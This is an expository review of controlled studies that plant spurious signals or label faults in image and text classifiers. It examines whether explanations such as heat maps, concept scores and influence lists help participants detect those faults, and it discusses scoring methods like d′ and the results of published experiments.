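# Controlled studies of whether explanations help real and simulated experts catch planted model errors

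## What a planted-error study is and why researchers run one

A planted-error study is an experiment on people who judge the work of an AI model. Researchers put a known fault into the model, its training data or its output. They show participants the output with an explanation of how the model arrived at it, and count how often the participants notice that something is wrong. A comparison group sees the output with no explanation, so the researchers can tell what the explanation added.

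Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, start from the case of an engineer who works on neural networks that detect knee arthritis in X-rays. She receives a finished model that is about to go into a hospital. Nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital tag, text in the image that correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. If her test images carry the same tags, the accuracy figures will look fine. But she can call up a heat map for any X-ray, a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the most weight in the model's decision. The question is whether the heat map will make her notice that the model relies on the tag.

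A lot has to go right for that to happen. The engineer has to open an X-ray that has a tag on it, and the map has to highlight the tag. She has to read the bright patch in the corner as a defect rather than noise, which takes some knowledge of what matters in a knee X-ray. Then she has to hold the model back. The engineer is hypothetical, but Adebayo and colleagues later trained real models on X-rays after pasting a tag onto those from one group of patients.

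The tag is an example of a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues point out that judging whether a signal is spurious takes knowledge of the domain. No formula can settle it, which is one reason it matters so much who the participants are.

### The kinds of explanation

In this field, "explanation" means any information about why a model gave its output, shown alongside that output. The kinds below differ a good deal in what they would show the engineer.

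Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME makes many copies of the input with some parts removed, records the model's output on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The weights in this sum are the explanation. For a model that predicts flu, a doctor might see "sneeze" and "headache" listed as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. For an image, the parts are patches of similar pixels. The weights describe the model only for inputs close to the original, so a feature that matters there may matter little elsewhere.

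*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature one score but calculates it with a rule from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk as 10% with no features revealed, 30% with only her age, 20% with only her blood pressure, and 60% with both. Age adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is 30. Blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is 20. The two scores and the starting 10% add up to the 60% prediction, and Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of dividing the credit that has this property and two other reasonable ones.

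Researchers often draw attributions for images as a heat map, also called a saliency map. The original method, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, so a pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. These maps tend to be noisy. A common alternative is Grad-CAM, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as working on the coarser internal maps of a late layer in the network. It weights each internal map by its average gradient, adds them up, and keeps only what counts in favour of the class. The result is a blurry blob over a region rather than scattered bright pixels.

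Concept scores work with ideas that a person would name, such as stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method, called TCAV. The user collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, and a simple classifier learns to separate the two by the activity they cause inside the network. This gives a direction inside the network that stands for "more striped". The concept score for zebras is the fraction of zebra images for which a small push in that direction raises the network's output for "zebra". Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard any concept whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The score covers a whole class, whereas a heat map covers one picture. However, the user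 has to name the concept, so the engineer gets a score for hospital tags only if she thinks to test for them.

Another approach traces a prediction back to the training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example had been absent. They compute this from the finished model, because retraining the model once per example would take far too long. The user sees a ranked list of the most influential training examples. In the engineer's case, the list might consist largely of other X-rays with the same tag, and she would have to spot what they have in common.

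A counterfactual explanation describes a change, ideally as small as possible, that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The explanation doesn't describe the model's inner workings. "Without the tag, the model would have reported a healthy knee" would reveal the defect at once, but there are usually many possible counterfactuals, and the user may get a different one.

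The last kind of explanation is the written rationale, a statement of reasons in ordinary prose that language models now produce on request. Rationales are the easiest kind to read, but it is hardest to know how to use them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) grants that a fluent rationale can help communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis, but argues that fluency is no evidence that the text identifies what drove the decision. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a similar point about the reasoning that language models write out before an answer, which may be a valid route to the answer and still leave out factors that affected what the model did.

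### Why the errors are planted

Models already have plenty of faults, so readers may wonder why researchers plant more instead of testing whether people catch the existing ones. For example, Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that turned out to rely on the type of scanner. Ribeiro and colleagues relay a case in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in the data.

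When a model's errors were not planted, nobody knows how many there were to catch, so researchers cannot calculate what share of them participants caught. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Without the headers, the classifier relies on the names of frequent posters instead. Those are two faults, and there may well be more, so a participant who finds one of them could have found half of the faults or a tenth.

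More diligence would not close this gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people want explanations because nobody can list every way a complex system might fail. This also makes it hard to grade explanations on natural failures, because the grader would need a complete list of them.

The situation is somewhat better for single outputs. If a set of cases has trustworthy answers, a researcher can count the model's wrong outputs, so some good studies do not plant errors. But from the answer key the researcher learns only that an output is wrong, not why, and so cannot tell whether a good explanation should have exposed the error or whether there was nothing visible to expose.

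A planted error is a fault that experimenters deliberately put into a model, its data or its output. Because they know what the fault is and who saw it, they can check whether each participant caught it. They can also show the same fault to one group with a heat map and to another without, and prepare a sound version of the model for comparison. A participant who distrusts everything will catch every planted error, and only her reaction to sound models or outputs will reveal that distrust. Researchers therefore compare the catch rate (the share of planted errors that a participant flags or overrides) with the false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs or models that she wrongly flags or overrides).

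One limitation of these studies is that researchers can plant only errors they have thought of, and these may be cruder than the ones a model picks up by itself. For example, a tag pasted into a corner is easy to see once a person looks there. How well a result applies to natural errors depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them, and the experiment alone cannot establish that.

### Faithful, predictable, useful for catching errors

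Three questions about explanations often get mixed up, and a good answer to one is no guarantee of a good answer to another.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case. For the engineer, that would be a heat map that highlights the knee joint when the model relies on the tag. Checking faithfulness requires a way to establish what the model relies on, but no participants.

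Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a test called forward simulation. A participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In a variant, the participant has to say what would need to change in the input for the model to give a different answer.

Planted-error studies test whether an explanation helps a person catch a model's errors. People can fail at this even when they can predict the model's outputs or have a faithful map, and they can succeed without either. For example, someone could work out that the model labels every X-ray with a tag as arthritis, predict its outputs perfectly from then on, and still see nothing wrong, perhaps because she assumes that the tag marks a specialist clinic. A radiologist who sees the map light up outside the joint may reject the model immediately without knowing what it would output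 for the next patient. A faithful map doesn't help if the user never opens an image with a tag, while an unfaithful one can lead to a correct alarm by luck, along with false alarms about sound models.

Catching an error also doesn't ensure that it gets fixed, because the engineer may notice the bright tag, feel uneasy, and sign off on the model anyway. The explanation then has low actionability, the degree to which an explanation leads someone to a concrete and useful decision or repair that they would not otherwise have made. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) grades actionability by how specific the action is and how well the evidence supports its usefulness. "Be careful with this model" scores low on both. "Remove the tags and retrain" is concrete, and it becomes well supported once someone has done it and shown that the new model relies on the knee.

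### Who takes part, and on what task

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels, a scheme that is still in use.

At the functionally-grounded level, there are no human participants. The researcher picks a measurable property to stand in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it uses, and computes it. At the human-grounded level, people do a simplified task. They can be lay people, which makes the study cheaper and the participant pool larger, and the researcher can control conditions that a hospital would never let her control. At the application-grounded level, people with the relevant expertise do all or part of the real task, and the researcher measures how well they do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give better identification of errors as one example of what to measure at this level.

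A real expert is a person with the training and experience that the task calls for, such as a radiologist reading X-rays or a fraud analyst reviewing card payments. An application-grounded study needs more than real experts. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) list the other requirements in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*: the real task, scored by what the organisation cares about; real data from the place of use; and a statistical design strong enough to isolate what the explanation adds to the model's prediction. They argue that existing studies fall short on at least one requirement. Some use crowdworkers in place of experts, some use toy tasks such as guessing a person's income, and some just ask participants how good they find the explanation, which roughly measures plausibility.

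Planted-error studies with human experts are slow and expensive. Experts have little time, and studies on human subjects need ethical approval. Researchers are therefore interested in simulated experts, which are programs that take the place of human participants. A simulated expert can be a fixed rule ("reject the model if the tag is among the three highest-scoring features"), a model trained to answer the study's question from the information a participant would see, or a language model prompted to answer as a radiologist would. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on both simulated and human subjects as early as 2016.

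A study with simulated experts is functionally grounded because no human takes part. The task can resemble an application-grounded one when the program works through real hospital images and writes its verdicts in a radiologist's vocabulary, but the program is still a proxy, like a count of features. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model in question. For a simulated expert, the corresponding check is whether it catches and misses the same planted errors as real experts who see the same explanations.

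## How an error is planted and how catching it is scored

Studies with real experts and with simulated ones start the same way. Researchers plant an error in the model, check that the model has it, and decide which groups to compare, what to tell participants, and what counts as catching the error. Each of these choices limits what the results can mean.

### Choosing the fault

A model learns by adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the labels on a set of training inputs, and then makes predictions on new inputs. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they enter this process.

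- **Data contamination** is a defect in the training inputs or labels. In a training set of birds and dogs, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. In another version they flipped the labels of 10% of the training images.
- **Model contamination** is a defect in the parameters. A bug in the code might reset part of a trained network to random values, and they reproduced this by resetting the last layer.
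- **Test-time contamination** is a defect in the inputs that a sound model receives later. They gave a working classifier of dog breeds pictures of breeds that it had never seen.

These faults differ in how much a participant can notice without an explanation. A network with a random last layer will mislabel a beagle as a pug, and anyone who knows dogs can see the mistake and reject the model. A network that has learned to rely on backgrounds still gets the breed right when the dog appears against the usual one, so its outputs look fine. In their user study, Adebayo and colleagues paired each of ten breeds with its own background (a canyon for beagles, snow for Great Pyrenees) and tested the model on pictures with the same pairings. Explanations can add the most in cases like this, where the outputs look right.

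Some researchers plant errors without using a trained model. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) told participants that a machine-learning system called SAL3 sorted items into two classes. SAL3 actually answered at random and was wrong half the time, and a separate algorithm produced plausible reasons for each answer. This design gives researchers full control over the errors, but it can only measure how far people are misled, because the answers have no reasoning behind them for an honest explanation to reveal.

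Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022), in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, used naturally occurring errors but controlled which ones each participant saw. They trained an ordinary classifier of film reviews and used LIME to search it for faults. One fault was that it often counted the word "recommend" as evidence of a negative review, whatever the context. They then picked the example reviews by hand, so that some participants saw the "recommend" error in every example and others saw a different error each time. Because the fault arose naturally, it is no cruder than other real faults. But the classifier may have other faults too, so a participant who complains about something else may well be right.

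### Checking that the fault took hold

A network trained on X-rays with a hospital tag might ignore the tag and base its predictions on the bones. A participant who approved that network would be right, but the study would record her answer as a miss. Researchers therefore need to show that the model relies on the planted signal before participants see it.

Adebayo and colleagues, in their 2022 study, use a measure called the spurious score. They pasted a tag onto the hand X-rays of all pre-puberty children in the training data, so that the tag predicted that class. To score the trained model, they take X-rays that have no tag and that the model does not already assign to the pre-puberty class, and add the tag to each. The spurious score is the share that the model now assigns to that class:

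score = P(model predicts the tag's class once the tag is added, given that it predicted another class without it)

If 200 X-rays qualify and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag appears, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 on any of their three planted signals, which were the tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They call a model normal only if it scores below 0.1 on all three signals for every class. A model that scores 0.4 is neither, and including it would make the comparison less clear. The strict rule for normal models matters as much as the rule for spurious ones, because a participant who flags a "sound" model that relies a little on stripes is partly right.

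The right check depends on the fault. Adebayo and colleagues tested their bird-and-dog network on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, and it still gave the label that matched the background 97% of the time.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, could measure the effect of a planted bias more precisely because a program drew all their images. The images show two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The researchers planted two biases, one in the animals' colour and one in the shape of the blocks. They could then redraw any image with a single attribute changed and see whether the model's answer changed. Changing the legs flipped the answer for 41.7% of images, the colour for 7.1%, the shape for 3.9% and the background for 2.6%. By this measure the background looks almost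 as important as the shape, although they had planted nothing in it, so they also checked whether a change pushed the model's score in a consistent direction. A straight-line fit accounted for 75% of the variation in the score for colour, 31% for shape and under 1% for background, so a person could not learn which way a change of background would push the score.

It also helps to check, before recruiting participants, whether the explanation exposes the fault. Because the tag's position is known, the 2022 study could compare each heat map with an ideal one that is bright only on the tag. Without such a check, a low catch rate is hard to interpret, because participants may have overlooked a fault that the explanation clearly showed, or the explanation may not have shown it.

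### Choosing the comparison groups

Some studies have no comparison group that sees only the model's predictions, so they don't measure how many errors people catch without explanations. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* compared three kinds of heat map only with each other. The 2022 study added a group that saw only the predictions.

Explanations usually come with extra images, and people may learn from the images alone, so Sixt and colleagues argue for a tougher comparison. Their output-only group saw 50 images, as many as the groups with explanations, in a grid sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. If an explanation beats this grid, the benefit can't be due to the number of examples. They also tested the grid on 50 people in a preliminary study to make sure it didn't make the task too easy. Only 49% of those kept in the analysis spotted the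 colour bias, which left room for an explanation to do better.

A third kind of group gets an explanation that is empty or wrong. People may look harder at a case simply because something is highlighted, so if a meaningless heat map raises the catch rate as much as a real one, the content of the real map didn't help. But an empty explanation can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 online participants had to predict a classifier's outputs, and people did worse with uninformative explanations than with none. A real explanation could therefore beat an empty one and still be no better than none, so a careful study compares it with both. Sadeghi and colleagues compared misleading explanations with none, which shows how plausible reasons affect people's trust in a bad system. No group saw accurate explanations, so the study can't show whether those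 would have done better.

To measure a false-alarm rate, a study needs some models or outputs that are sound. In the first experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, all six groups saw faulty explanations. The researchers could show that people were less willing to recommend the classifier when the errors formed a pattern than when they were scattered, but not how many people would have objected to a sound classifier. Sixt and colleagues measure false alarms differently, by asking about attributes that the model ignores, such as the background, and counting a false alarm when a participant calls one relevant.

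Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but excluding participants afterward can make them less so. Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written answers showed that they had badly misunderstood the task. This removed 9 of 80 participants from the output-only group, 18 of 80 from the group with counterfactuals and 21 of 80 from the group with concepts. The exclusions were reasonable and planned in advance, but if an explanation confuses people and the analysis leaves out the most confused, the explanation looks better than it would in practice.

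### What participants know and what they judge

The engineer with the knee X-rays did not know that a tag might matter. Many studies do tell participants what to look for, so they only have to confirm a suspicion rather than come up with one themselves. Adebayo and colleagues tested both conditions in 2022 by randomly splitting 200 participants into a group that was told about possible spurious signals and a "blinded" group that was not.

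A study can easily spoil its blinding by hinting at the planted error. A background that looks pasted in will make people wonder about backgrounds, which is one reason Sixt and colleagues drew their own animals. Their tutorial videos also used different biases from the ones in the test. But they then asked about five named attributes in turn ("How relevant is <attribute> for the system?"), which is a strong hint because participants don't have to think of colour themselves. The role participants are given matters too. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues had people act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and testers expect to find faults. Sadeghi and colleagues instead told participants they were helping to label a large dataset, because people who know the purpose of a study may change their behaviour. This is closer to ordinary work, where errors are also much rarer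 and people may be less watchful.

Participants can judge a single case or a whole model. Sadeghi and colleagues gave each participant eight cases and asked them to decide, for each one, whether to go along with SAL3. Bracamonte and colleagues showed participants four examples, told them the classifier was 89% accurate, and then asked them to judge the classifier as a whole. A fault like the one with "recommend" is hard to see in a single review, where it might be an accident, but much easier to see across four.

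The two kinds of judgement can also have different right answers. A model that relies on the tag will label most tagged X-rays correctly. A participant asked whether one of those correct diagnoses is right should accept it, but if she is asked whether the hospital should use the model, the same X-ray gives her a reason to say no. A study that plants a fault in the model but scores people on single outputs may count someone as wrong for noticing the fault.

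### What counts as a catch

In both studies by Adebayo and colleagues, participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). This is close to a real decision, but the rating depends on both whether participants noticed the fault and whether they minded it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, users called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Ratings in the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret, because a participant who chose 3 may have found the fault and thought it minor, or may have had no idea whether the model was faulty.

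Sadeghi and colleagues measured overrides by recording each participant's own answer, showing her SAL3's answer, and then letting her keep or change hers. This measures what people do, which may differ from how much they say they trust the system. It is informative only when her first answer differs from the system's, because someone who had already made the same mistake was not led into it by the explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of how people combine their own judgement with a model's, counts only such disagreements. For data without a first answer, it estimates the acceptance rate using a control group that sees no advice. If 40% of the control group give the model's answer and 70% of those who see the advice do, the advice raised the share by 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the acceptance rate is 50%.

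One way to measure error detection is to ask participants which feature the model wrongly relies on. The attribute questions in the study by Sixt and colleagues do this, and are scored by the percentage of correct answers, with 50% expected from guessing. Unlike a recommendation rating, this measure gives no credit for rejecting a model for an irrelevant reason.

Some studies score whether participants diagnose the error correctly by asking them to explain in their own words what is wrong and having other people grade the answers. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a classifier they had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Students saw ten predictions, including a husky on snow that the model called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Three evaluators then read each student's reasoning and decided by majority whether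 it mentioned snow or background. A little under half of the students mentioned it before seeing any explanation, but all of them also suggested other patterns. Under this rule, one right guess among several wrong ones counts as a diagnosis. Bracamonte and colleagues sorted written reasons by whether they cited evidence from the explanations, cited the accuracy figure or gave nothing specific. Two raters coded a fifth of the answers to check their agreement, which was 0.72 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

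### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to tell real detection from general distrust. The theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the same evidence.

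*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the simplest version of the theory to people who work with automated aids. This version assumes that every case gives the participant some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amounts follow a bell curve across sound cases, and a curve of the same width but with a higher average across faulty cases. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Because the curves overlap, the participant needs a threshold, and she flags every case whose evidence exceeds it.

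Both numbers can be calculated from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. We set the average for sound cases at 0, the average for faulty cases at d′ and the threshold at t. z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) = 0 and z(10%) = −1.28.

- The false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve above t, so t = −z(false-alarm rate).
- The catch rate is the share of the faulty curve above t, so z(catch rate) = d′ − t.

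Adding t to both sides of the second equation gives

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The bias, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the threshold:

c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A positive c means the participant is reluctant to flag, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) calls a conservative bias, and a negative c means she flags readily.

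In a hypothetical study, participants judge 100 cases, 20 of which contain a planted error. One group sees no explanation, a second sees explanation A, and a third sees explanation B.

| Group | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Explanation A | 14 (70%) | 20 (25%) | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Explanation B | 14 (70%) | 8 (10%) | 1.81 | 0.38 |

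For explanation A, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(25%) is −0.674. So d′ = 0.524 + 0.674 = 1.20, and c = −½(0.524 − 0.674) = 0.08.

A and B have equal catch rates, but A only made people more suspicious. People with no explanation have a d′ of 1.28. If they lowered their threshold until they flagged 25% of the sound cases, they would catch about 73% of the errors, slightly more than people caught with A. A stern instruction to be careful might have had the same effect as A. B raised the catch rate without adding false alarms. The threshold t is 1.28 both with B and with no explanation, so B did not make people more suspicious. B's c is also lower than in the group with no explanation, but this is because the faulty cases stand out more, which moves the midpoint between the curves up.

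A might still be worth having if missing an error does far more harm than a false alarm, as it could in cancer screening. But that would justify more suspicion and give little reason to favor the explanation.

The share of correct judgements is a poor substitute for d′. Someone who never flags anything gets 80 of the 100 cases right, while people with explanation A get 74. The share also changes with the number of planted errors. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate avoid this problem because the first is calculated only from cases with a planted error and the second only from cases without one, a point *Represented but misread* (2026) makes about the same two rates in a study of whether language models can recognise AI-written text.

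A few practical complications come up often:

- If a participant catches all 20 errors, z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard fix: add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faulty cases, and do the same for false alarms. A perfect catch rate becomes 20.5/21, or 97.6%.
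- Ratings on a scale need no arbitrary cut-off between "recommend" and "reject". A researcher can calculate how often a randomly chosen faulty model gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. This number is called the AUC, and d′ is then √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* uses this version, which doesn't depend on where anyone sets a threshold.
- Definitions of a "hit" vary. In *Beyond AI advice*, a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. If the responses are otherwise the same, d′ comes out unchanged and c changes sign, so a reader who compares biases across studies has to check the labels.

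A good explanation could get a low d′ for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces, too little viewing time and lack of training among the things that keep people from noticing a cue.

### Many judgements from the same person

Sadeghi and colleagues collected eight judgements from each of 162 people, 1,296 in total. These judgements are not independent, because some people are more suspicious than others or happen to know the subject, so one answer from a person partly predicts her next one. In studies with a tag or a similar signal, the dependence can be extreme. Once a participant has worked out that the tag is the problem, she may catch the next ten cases without effort, and all ten catches then reflect a single discovery.

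A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If each person makes m judgements and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the judgements are worth as much as

total number of judgements / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 8 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.4, and 1,296 judgements are worth 540. With a ρ of 0.5 they are worth 288. An analysis that ignores this will overstate its own precision. Suppose each of two groups had 81 people and half of the judgements in a group were overrides. The naive margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, and at a ρ of 0.2 the correct one is about 6.

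However many judgements (m) each person makes, those of 162 people with a ρ of 0.2 are never worth more than 162/0.2 = 810 independent ones. Only adding people can raise that limit. But a few judgements per person don't measure any individual precisely. If one participant worked through the 100 invented cases with no explanation, her d′ of 1.28 would have a standard error of about 0.34. Chance could easily make two participants differ by 0.53, the gap between explanation B and no explanation.

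The formula applies when each person belongs to a single group. If the same people judge some cases with an explanation and some without, their general suspicion affects both kinds of case and largely cancels out, so the study needs fewer participants. But anyone who learns about the tag from a heat map still knows about it in cases without one. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues varied some factors within each person and others between people.

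Researchers can handle the dependence by calculating d′ for each participant before comparing participants, or by using a regression with a separate baseline for each participant. Pooling everyone's answers first can understate their ability. For example, two people might both have a d′ of 2, but one flags readily and catches 98% of errors with 50% false alarms, while the other is cautious and catches 50% with 2% false alarms. Their pooled rates are about 74% and 26%, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* reports d′ for each participant as well as for the whole sample, in case a poor overall result hides a few people who do well.

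If 200 people judge one network with one tag, the study has tested many people but only one fault, and a more conspicuous tag might have changed every answer. Adebayo and colleagues partly allowed for this in their calculations without participants by training five networks from different random starting points for each condition. To learn how people respond to planted faults in general, researchers would also have to vary the fault, and each new fault needs its own trained model and a check that the fault is present.

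## Studies that plant a defect in a whole classifier

When participants judge a whole model, they usually say whether they would trust or deploy it. The best-known early result was encouraging. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested their classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed its predictions on ten pictures to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and asked whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted patches of snow, and answered the same questions. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3.

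The design gave the students a lot of help. Both of the model's mistakes pointed to snow, and the researchers picked the pictures, so nobody had to search for one that would expose the fault. Later experiments took away some of this help, and people did worse. The study also had no group that answered the questions twice without an explanation in between, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

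### Fifty-four testers and five models

Adebayo and colleagues (2020) recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers and, for each model, saw pictures of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the model's label and a heat map. They rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was to be sold, then picked a reason from a list or wrote their own.

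The five conditions were a sound model, a model with a randomly reset last layer, a model trained on random labels, a model that had learned to rely on backgrounds, and a sound model tested on breeds that were not in its training data. The heat maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the picture with random noise, which makes the map less speckled. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The table gives the median ratings, with the averages in brackets where the paper reports them.

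| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

One pair of numbers in the bottom row can't be right. On a scale that starts at 1, a median of 2 requires an average of at least 1.5, so SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are probably swapped in one of the two places in the paper. Either way, people clearly rejected the model trained on random labels. They also rejected the model with the reset layer and the model tested on unknown breeds.

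In all three cases they mostly gave the wrong labels as their reason and seldom mentioned the heat maps. This is unsurprising, because a model trained on random labels for ten breeds should be right only about one time in ten. A subtler labelling fault would have tested the maps better, but they would probably have failed the test. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped only 10% of the labels in a separate calculation, the map for a mislabelled training picture looked much like the map from a model that had learned the correct label. Their similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical.

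The paper concludes that people relied primarily on the model's predictions. That fits the three models with visibly wrong labels well, but not the model that relied on backgrounds, whose labels looked fine. For that model, most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, so they were looking at the map. Their ratings varied widely, though, and some people still recommended the model.

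The ratings depended on the kind of map. With Gradient, participants rated the background model an average of 1.5 points lower than the sound model, and with SmoothGrad 1.8 points lower. With Integrated Gradients they rated it slightly higher, so those participants couldn't tell the two models apart. Yet Integrated Gradients had ranked first of 15 methods in one of the paper's calculations, which compared maps of a bird-and-dog network with an ideal map that was bright only on the background. A method can score well on such a measure and still be of little use to a person looking at the map.

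It is also unclear how much the better maps helped, because everyone in the study saw a heat map. A tester who sees many beagles in front of the same canyon might become suspicious even without a map. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the labels because they know dogs, and might behave differently on a task where they can't check the answer.

### Warned and unwarned participants

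In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, some participants got a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. About half of the 200 had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, with the help of SmoothGrad heat maps, concept scores, lists of influential training examples, or nothing beyond the predictions. These are the median ratings:

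| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who saw only the model's predictions were willing to recommend the faulty model, whether or not they had been warned. Only warned participants who saw concept scores clearly rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works for people who don't already know about the signal.

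The medians support a somewhat milder reading. Without a warning, people rated the faulty model 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they also saw any of the three kinds of explanation, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. With heat maps and concept scores, the sound model still got a 4, so general suspicion doesn't explain the drop. With training examples, the sound model also got a 3, so general suspicion might explain it. The explanations seem to have caused some doubt about the faulty model, but a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using it.

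The one clear success is also open to doubt. Among people with concept scores, the warning lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the sound model's by a point, so the gap between the models stayed the same. The warning may have made these people stricter (a change in response bias) rather than better at telling the models apart (a change in sensitivity). Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and an AUC calculated from the full set of ratings would be a better guide. The medians may also be noisy, since warned people who saw only predictions preferred the faulty model to the sound one for no obvious reason.

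Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to the engineer with the knee X-rays. First, a low rating doesn't show that a participant found the defect, since someone who gives the faulty model a 2 may just dislike the look of the explanation. Participants did write down their reasons, but the paper's conclusions rest on the ratings. Second, the paper's calculations cover X-rays of hands and knees, but its participants judged photos of dogs and were not chosen for expertise in dogs. A radiologist might reject a model that relies on a hospital tag much faster than a student rejects one that relies on a stripe on a photo of a boxer. She might also have strong views about other parts of the map and raise more false alarms.

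### Why a map can show a known fault and miss an unknown one

Here, a fault is called known if the person checking the model has the particular spurious signal in mind and wants to confirm or rule it out, and unknown if she has no idea what to look for. Several earlier papers reported that explanations expose spurious signals, while others reported that people struggle to find them. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the successes came mostly from known faults.

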